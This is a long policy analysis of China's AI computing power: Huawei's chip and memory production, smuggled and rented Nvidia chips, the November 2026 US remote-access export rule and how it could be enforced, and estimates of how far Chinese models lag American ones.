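Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips, and all are increasing production. Cambricon's are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If Huawei accounts for 80 percent of Chinese production, the total for 2026 is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 5 percent of Nvidia's output. But the other companies' growth won't simply add to Huawei's, because they need the same HBM. Epoch assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as the others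 take more.

China's share of the computing power already in use is larger than its share of production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) has the best current estimate. Drawing mainly on customs records, it estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. An Epoch estimate from April implies a similar share for China. It put smuggled chips at about 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, which implies that China had about 2 million of the world's just over 15 million.

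China's 10 percent share includes Nvidia chips that it has bought legally or smuggled in over several years. Without more of these chips, its share would fall. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Huawei's unit output is growing less than twofold in 2026, and the company is switching to a chip with a lower rating than the 910C.

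### The case for a faster rise

Chinese factories could soon make far more processors than Epoch's projections require. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC aims to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 by 2030. Huawei is adding two plants of its own. SMIC's yields are well below TSMC's, and turning a wafer into a finished Ascend takes about eight months, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC. Even so, Patel and colleagues calculate that with unlimited HBM Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 4 million H100s, or 17 percent of Nvidia's output.

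A lot therefore depends on how quickly CXMT can switch to HBM. In Epoch's figures, it uses a fifth of its DRAM capacity for HBM in 2028. If Beijing ordered it to use half, and CXMT had the tools and kept its yields up, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would rise to about 2.5 percent of Nvidia's. CXMT could still buy the tools in September 2025. It wasn't on the US Entity List, and Japanese suppliers could sell it the machines that make the vertical connections.

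A Chinese EUV machine would matter more in the long run because it would remove the limit on processor speed. Epoch doesn't expect one until after 2030. In a comment under *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader guesses that China might have EUV by 2030 and then overtake the United States as American data centres run short of electricity. Even after a first machine worked, Chinese firms would have to build many of them and SMIC would have to develop a production process around them.

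Huawei plans to increase density without EUV by stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. China has long experience in chip packaging, and American controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. Huawei is starting with phone chips because smaller dies are less likely to have defects. In Epoch's calculation, if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies have no defects, the same rate of defects per square millimetre would leave 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre AI dies without one (0.7^(800/137)). A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work (0.7 × 0.7), but only 1 or 2 percent of the AI stacks would, before counting bonding failures.

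Huawei doesn't plan an Ascend chip with stacked circuits until 2030. One of its scientists argues that Nvidia will soon run into the same physical limits, according to The Next Web's *Huawei scientist says Nvidia will soon hit the same chip wall*. But Nvidia is expected to stack circuits in 2028, using layers about twice as dense as SMIC's.

In the meantime Huawei connects more chips together. It already sells a system of 384 Ascend chips, has announced one of 8,192, and says its largest "superclusters" can support up to 1 million, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. But linking chips doesn't increase the number Huawei can make, and a single 1-million-chip cluster would use two thirds of its 2026 production. Data crossing the 8,192-chip system also passes through shared connections that can become congested, whereas any chip in Nvidia's 72-chip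 rack can reach any other at full speed.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents running on 170 megawatts, roughly three times as much power per unit of computing as the world average. China has plenty of electricity, so this is more of an expense than a barrier. The site has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

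It is less clear how well such clusters train new models. DeepSeek tried to train one on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

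If Meituan's claim is true, it matters a lot for a ceiling on AI development, because such a ceiling depends on China's total computing power, not its share. DeepSeek plans a data centre with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. At full rated speed, these chips would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the proposed US–China agreement described earlier, in under two hours. At a tenth of that speed, they would take less than a day. Export controls that keep Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's output can preserve an American lead, but they are far too weak to enforce a ceiling that low.

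Some also argue that the controls created Huawei's market. Nvidia had 66 percent of China's AI chip market in 2024, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that its share had dropped to zero and that US policy had "already largely backfired". Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. It can spend the money on better chips, and Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips are helping it find and fix problems in its software. Huang has a commercial interest in the question, but the controls probably did create demand for Huawei's chips.

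Huawei might have grown even without the controls, because China was trying to replace foreign chips before the controls began. Beijing has also kept Nvidia out. When Washington licensed the H200 for sale in China, Beijing told Chinese companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. Huawei has more orders than it can fill, so it can't yet make full use of its captive market.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

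Epoch's projection would be badly wrong if Huawei reached 10 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 without smuggling on a vast scale. That would take about 10 million Ascend 960s, nearly seven times as many chips as Huawei is making in 2026. Signs would appear well beforehand, such as CXMT using 100,000 wafers a month for HBM during 2027, or a teardown finding a Chinese processor denser than DUV machines can print. If a Chinese EUV machine produced commercial chips before 2030, that would undermine the rest of the forecast.

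The view that the controls have failed can be tested earlier, in 2027, the first year in which Huawei won't be able to draw on its stockpile of Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If that view is right, Huawei should make well over 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, and teardowns should find Chinese HBM in most of the chips that use HBM. A fall in production or continued reliance on smuggled memory would be strong evidence against that view.

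The early signs are mixed. Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and blamed a shortage of components, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek's planned data centre alone would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch thinks Huawei can make in 2026. Huawei has brought the 960DT forward, which suggests that it is confident about its designs, but it could still lack the memory to make many of the chips.

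## How much foreign computing power still reaches China?

Chinese developers also use many foreign chips. The best available estimate is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies were probably renting a similar amount or more in data centres abroad. Together that is around 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Licensed sales could be larger than either source, but they seem to have supplied few chips in 2026. These figures are rough because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies don't publish who rents their chips.

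### Smuggled chips

The estimate of 660,000 comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch measures the same trade at two points, as chips leave legitimate supply chains and as dealers sell them inside China, and combines the results.

For the first measurement, Epoch adds up the chips named in American indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers that number because some allegations may be false and some shipments may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that journalists and prosecutors detect a quarter of the trade, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent, so each detected chip could represent between 1.25 and 10 smuggled ones. Epoch bases the guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion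 and corporate fraud, which may not carry over to chips. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

For the second estimate, Epoch multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median is 700,000, with an even wider range.

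Two cases make up almost nine tenths of the alleged total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. Epoch counts this as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment gives a figure of only $510 million for the servers that reached China, but it also alleges that most of the front company's orders went there. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says it does "legitimate and lawful business", according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. The cases that have ended in guilty pleas are much smaller. One, against a company called Hao Global, involved 1,776 H100s.

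Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent.

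Customs records provide better independent evidence. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs agencies can disagree for innocent reasons, such as how they record goods in transit, but this gap is large and covers only one route.

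Tracing individual shipments has turned up much less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian records.

Nobody has a good estimate for 2026. Epoch thinks the exposure of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow. But selling banned chips is legal inside China, so dealers there have little to fear. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300, one of its most advanced chips, was found in a data centre used by China Telecom. None of these figures include the smuggled memory that goes into Huawei's own chips.

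### Licensed sales

Until April 2025, Nvidia could sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the export rules. China bought almost $18 billion worth, which Epoch counts as around 220,000 H100-equivalents. The US government then required a licence for the H20. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

In January 2026 BIS opened a way to sell China something much better. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions:

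- Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exports can't delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment on US soil, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first.
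- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

These terms would allow very large sales. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, says licences reportedly allow up to 75,000 H200s per customer. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so twelve customers buying their full allowance would get the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s, as much computing power as Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

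It is much harder to establish how many chips were delivered than what the terms were. In April, Epoch called the effect on legal shipments uncertain. Jensen Huang claimed that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero, which suggests that few H200s arrived. His claim is also consistent with Beijing's instruction to keep Nvidia hardware for operations abroad.

US and Chinese policies together leave little room for H200 sales to Chinese companies. Washington will consider sales only to buyers inside China, and it still presumes that it will refuse any sale to a Chinese company's overseas sites. Beijing prefers that the chips go to those overseas sites rather than to buyers inside China. Guidance that BIS issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence wherever they are, according to Wise (2026), a lawyer at Crowell & Moring. Until November,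 a Chinese company could avoid both governments' restrictions by renting chips owned by somebody else in a third country.

### Rented chips

In cloud computing, the customer sends data and programs to remote chips and gets back results. A Chinese company could therefore use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it can't legally buy, without anyone smuggling them into China. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models this way in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by TechSpot.

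King estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from press reports of actual rentals, and she thinks the truth is probably near it. The upper figure is everything cloud companies could rent to anyone. To calculate it, she starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting those sold to China or to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million, subtracting those reserved for American AI labs leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave 9 million.

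A ChinaTalk simulation gives a similar figure, about 1 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including what it rents from Western clouds. A colleague estimated that Chinese AI services need 2.8 million, but he admits to a lot of guesswork, so the close match isn't strong evidence.

China's overseas computing power can also be estimated from its electricity use. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China's overseas AI computing to draw 794 megawatts by the end of 2026, including 506 megawatts in South-east Asia, according to Lebanon24's summary of an article in The Diplomat. At the world's average power use per chip, that much power would run about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

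Rented chips abroad are less useful to China than chips in China because the US government can pressure their owners. But they are among the best chips in the world, and renting 1 million H100-equivalents would add about 50% to China's computing power, which Epoch's figures imply was 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese internet company. Before November, it could have done this without US permission. Now the sale needs a licence for two separate reasons.

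The first concerns the customer. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre in any foreign country that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. At 15,800 TPP per H100, the threshold is about 760 chips. For Nvidia's newer B200, which Epoch counts as about two and a half H100s, it is roughly 300.

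The second reason is location. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files a monthly report on who received which chips and how many, but they still need a licence if they rent too much computing power to Chinese companies.

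The Malaysian company can't avoid the threshold by putting 500 of the chips in Johor and 500 in Singapore if the two sites work as one. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. Sites with no such links count separately. Chinese companies would need almost 900 unconnected data centres to keep renting 670,000 H100-equivalents with each site below the threshold. They could use these sites to answer users' questions, but they couldn't combine the chips for a large training run.

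The rule also covers access "to or for" a Chinese company through a middleman, according to the National Law Review (2026). It applies to chips already in place too. If the Malaysian company first rents to Indonesian banks and later wants to switch to a Chinese customer, it needs permission.

Data centres that were already above the threshold when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every year or two, but it has little effect on one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

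Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an app shows each user, are exempt. The customer must use the computing power for nothing else, and the company claiming the exemption must file a notice with BIS. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is an obvious candidate. But the same chips can also train a language model, so somebody has to check how the customer uses them.

The rule is much better suited to preserving an American lead than to enforcing a limit on computation. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the proposed US–China agreement, in under six weeks. A Chinese company could therefore exceed that limit without renting enough chips to need a licence. The rule also seems to leave out data centres inside the United States, since it applies to exports and transfers abroad.

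BIS may have trouble defending the rule in court. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such rentals. The House has passed the bill, but an earlier version stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

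BIS now says it already had the power to restrict chips that Chinese-headquartered entities rent abroad. Its October 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS reads those words as covering rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this reading would make years of ordinary rentals retroactively illegal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims contestable. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

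### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS has few resources to enforce the controls. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would be too little, and they describe its technology as outdated (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). BIS also can't see who rents computing power, because cloud companies, as far as King knows, don't report this to the US government. ChinaTalk argues that Washington can't enforce even its existing policies without a system of customer checks.

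The rule makes sellers do most of the checking. An exporter must keep records of how the data centre screens its customers, including for indirect ownership or control by Chinese companies. If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

This works less well as chips change hands. Nvidia sells some chips directly and many more through server makers, distributors and scattered small resellers. Under the general rules, Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does unless it knows what the reseller plans to do. Nvidia isn't allowed to deliberately avoid finding out, but a well-constructed shell company may leave no evidence of the plan.

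In November, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. This limit is far looser than the BIS rule. An operator with 100,000 H100s could meet this limit while renting 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, which is more than sixty times the BIS threshold.

BIS also needs help from governments that profit from the trade. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that it has told operators to follow those rules. The government will also make operators disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. But Malaysia's trade minister says he has seen no documented evidence of tenants sending chips on to China. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026)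 reports that Singapore said it doesn't condone companies using their connection with the country to break other countries' laws, and that it is reviewing the details with American officials. Thailand has ordered an assessment.

None of these three governments has openly defied the rule, probably because their data centres need American chips. But cooperation requires legal powers as well as willingness. Lebanon24 notes that Singapore and Malaysia have laws to control re-exports of sensitive goods, while Thailand hasn't fully implemented its system and Indonesia has no dedicated one. If a country tolerates evasion, BIS says it could respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations.

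Industry expects delays more than cancellations. The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’: US chip curbs could slow Asean data centre growth* quotes an analyst at Macquarie Capital who predicts a "slowdown, not a halt". Operators in Malaysia have contracted for 8.4 gigawatts of power, and only about 30 percent of that is linked to American companies. The rest includes the operators most exposed to the rule. An adviser to AI companies told CNA that projects with Chinese links could wait months for chips, and that lenders won't commit money without a delivery date. American cloud companies stand to gain because they don't need a licence for the five countries.

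More restrictions may follow. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reported in November that lawmakers wanted to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the MATCH Act to that bill.

### Checks that are feasible within a year

Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year. They rated how hard it would be for state-backed buyers, companies using shell firms, and professional smugglers to evade each of ten such checks. They based the ratings on their own judgement rather than on tests.

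| Question | Check | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | On-site inspection | High |
| | Random requests to return a chip | High |
| | Measuring response times | High |
| | Inspection by fixed cameras | Medium |
| | Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium |
| | Tracing shipping documents | Low |
| Who is using it? | Deeper customer checks | Medium |
| | Independent audits of those checks | Medium |
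| What is it doing? | Audits of the computing power supplied to each customer | Medium |
| | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low |

The Supermicro case suggests that on-site inspection is less reliable than a high rating implies. Prosecutors say the defendants filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company submit its representatives' credentials in advance, and that inspectors check them on arrival and confirm that the equipment works. Inspectors can also identify a powered-on chip by a cryptographic key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a serial-number sticker.

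With random return requests, BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If 50,000 of a company's 136,000 chips were missing, as in the Megaspeed allegations, ten random requests would have about a 99 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip (1 − (86/136)^10). The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips regularly. But BIS doesn't yet have the register, and embassy staff would have to learn to recognise fakes.

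The response-time method calculates the maximum distance between a chip and a trusted server from how quickly the chip replies. The server sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, takes at least 26 milliseconds. A faster reply proves that the chip is closer. Smugglers could take over the server, or use unusually direct cables to make a distant chip look nearer than it would over ordinary networks. The method also can't find chips that are in transit or switched off, although a registered chip that stops replying would give BIS a reason to investigate.

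This would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate some kind of location check for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law when Avellar and Grunewald published their study in September.

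Location checks would mainly help against smuggling. They don't help with rented chips, which are where their owner says they are. To control rentals, BIS has to know who the customer is and how much computing power it uses, and the checks available for this are weaker. An auditor can calculate a customer's total by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. But a customer can spread its work across several cloud companies, so those companies would have to share their records, as banks do to detect fraud. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing power, so a determined buyer might get enough at home or from smugglers.

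## How much time does a shortage of chips buy?

Huawei will make about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, yet the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones. If computing power alone decided what a country could build, the lag would probably be years. It is shorter partly because Chinese developers use many chips that Huawei didn't make, and partly because matching what another developer has already done takes much less computing power than doing it first. This second reason limits how long any shortage of chips can delay a country that is following others.

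### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. The leading open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), so the comparison also roughly measures China's lag.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the world's best models by an average of four months since January. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and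 counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. That threshold is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows why the choice of test matters. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. On scores alone, then, Kimi was at least five months behind at release. But its margin of error runs from 148 to 159, so under the looser test, it can count as level with models newer than Gemini 3 Pro.

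In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared two Chinese models with older closed ones on hacking alone. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran them ten times against a simulated company network. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

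AISI doesn't know whether the narrower gap will last. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has ever recorded, and GLM-5.2 matched only the models before those two.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag across a wider range of skills. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two whose questions aren't public. Its statistical method comes from educational testing and treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

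p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for American models with the same ability as DeepSeek V4. The match was GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own technical paper as putting the lag at three to six months.

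The gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 was small on public tests and large on private ones. DeepSeek V4 came within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on a set of science questions and on three mathematics contests. On CAISI's own software test, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, reports that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four-month gap gives eight months, which agrees with CAISI's figure. The post also warns that private tests can exaggerate the gap if an outside company runs the Chinese model badly. CAISI guarded against this by running DeepSeek V4 on chips it controlled and reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results.

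Moonshot's Kimi K3 reopened the argument in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited rankings by the evaluation company Arena, where Kimi beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, Kimi did much worse than the best American models in joint hacking tests by the two government institutes. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), models tried to exploit 41 flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi did so in none. Kimi completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable American models.

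In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated a provisional ECI score for Kimi K3 and found that American models had reached that level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The analyst also estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview about 9 to 11 months after its announcement in April. The second figure is less certain because it is a forecast based on an estimated score for Mythos, but it is closer to what a government wants to know, which is how long it will take China to match the best American models.

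The newest estimate, from October, puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Six to eight months seems a fair reading of the evidence for 2026. It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking, because AISI's estimate fell between 2025 and 2026 while Epoch's general measure rose from three months to four.

### Why the lag is so short

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia exaggerates China's shortage. By Epoch AI's count of all the AI chips sold since 2022, including the Nvidia chips that China bought or smuggled, China has about a seventh as much computing power as the United States. Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad. The gap between individual companies can be wider. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

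A single training run also uses only a small part of a country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That would take 10,000 H100s about 17 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, and China had the equivalent of about 2 million. OpenAI may have used eleven times as much compute for GPT-5, though Epoch calls that estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower.

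Most of an AI company's computing power goes into experiments, and a shortage hurts these most. A company with few chips can test fewer ideas and may not find out whether they work on a large model. American companies also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Epoch AI therefore doubts that Chinese companies invent better methods faster than their American rivals. DeepSeek has produced several important methods, but OpenAI and Google developed most of the biggest advances. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives more credit to skill and points out that Z.ai has worked on its line of models for longer than almost anyone else. Skill surely helps, but American companies have plenty of it too.

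Copying a method is easier than inventing it, because researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to one another, and a rival who knows that something is possible knows where to look. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Several companies produced their own versions of OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, within months of its release. But a company that copies a method still has to get it working and then train a new model, which might take three months. American companies can also copy Chinese methods, especially when the developer publishes the model.

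Distillation transfers ability only from a stronger model to a weaker one. A developer collects many of the stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. According to Epoch, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude. About 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek's R1 were enough to pass much of its reasoning ability to other models.

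The savings from distillation are hard to measure because they vary widely between tests. Epoch found that distilling R1 cut the training compute needed several-fold on one set of science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more on a set of mathematics problems. It guesses that across a broad range of skills, distillation can narrow a tenfold compute gap "several times" but not close it. Small distilled models perform much worse than the original. On a difficult mathematics contest, R1 scores 80 percent, a distilled model of similar size scores 73 percent, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scores 29 percent.

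A company can also distil only the answers it can get from another model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi's weak hacking results. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous hacking requests, so their answers contain few examples to learn from. The two institutes switched those safeguards off for their tests. If this explanation is right, American companies can protect some of their lead by restricting what their models will do for the public, and more of it by keeping their best models private.

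Benchmarks measure only part of the gap. A model that succeeds in one of ten attempted attacks has shown that it can carry one out, but anyone relying on it needs a much higher success rate. Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a company can serve at once. A country with few chips might train an excellent model and still be unable to run enough copies for its businesses, researchers or armed forces.

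For everyday commercial work, though, the gap may already be too small to matter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's unusually fast revenue growth.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Estimates differ on how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it falls about threefold a year, which means it halves every seven or eight months. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that it falls about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean no progress, while a factor of 50 would mean that a training run that needs 100,000 chips this year would need 2,000 next year.

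The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already demonstrated. A developer who is catching up can use published methods and distil existing models, so it should save more than a developer doing something for the first time. The low and high estimates partly measure different things, so both can be right.

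Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the model. Epoch AI points out that some inventions, including the transformer design behind modern language models, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. An industry-wide average could therefore overstate the gains of a developer with few chips.

### A formula for the delay

Suppose that a dangerous system would take C units of compute to train today, and that a holdout such as China has 1/R of that amount. The requirement falls g-fold a year, so after t years it is C/g^t. The holdout's own compute grows h-fold a year and reaches (C/R) × h^t. The holdout can build the system when the two amounts are equal:

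(C/R) × h^t = C/g^t

(g × h)^t = R

t = ln R / (ln g + ln h)

The table gives the delay in years if the holdout doubles its compute every year (h = 2). Epoch AI expects Huawei's chip output to nearly double in 2026, so doubling every year is a plausible rate for China.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed (g) | R = 10 | R = 25 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
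| 6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The values of R are illustrative, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. The middle value is the ratio between Huawei and Nvidia. With R = 25, the holdout needs 4.6 years if methods never improve, 1.8 years if they improve at the threefold rate, and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. If a dangerous system needs no more compute than today's frontier models, which take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, China already has enough chips and there is no delay.

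Extra restrictions add less time than one might expect because the delay grows with the logarithm of R. Halving the holdout's compute adds less than five months at the threefold rate and just over three at the sixfold rate. Rented chips probably provide about a third of China's computing power. If the November 2026 rule removed all of them at once, R would rise by half, adding between two and three months at those rates.

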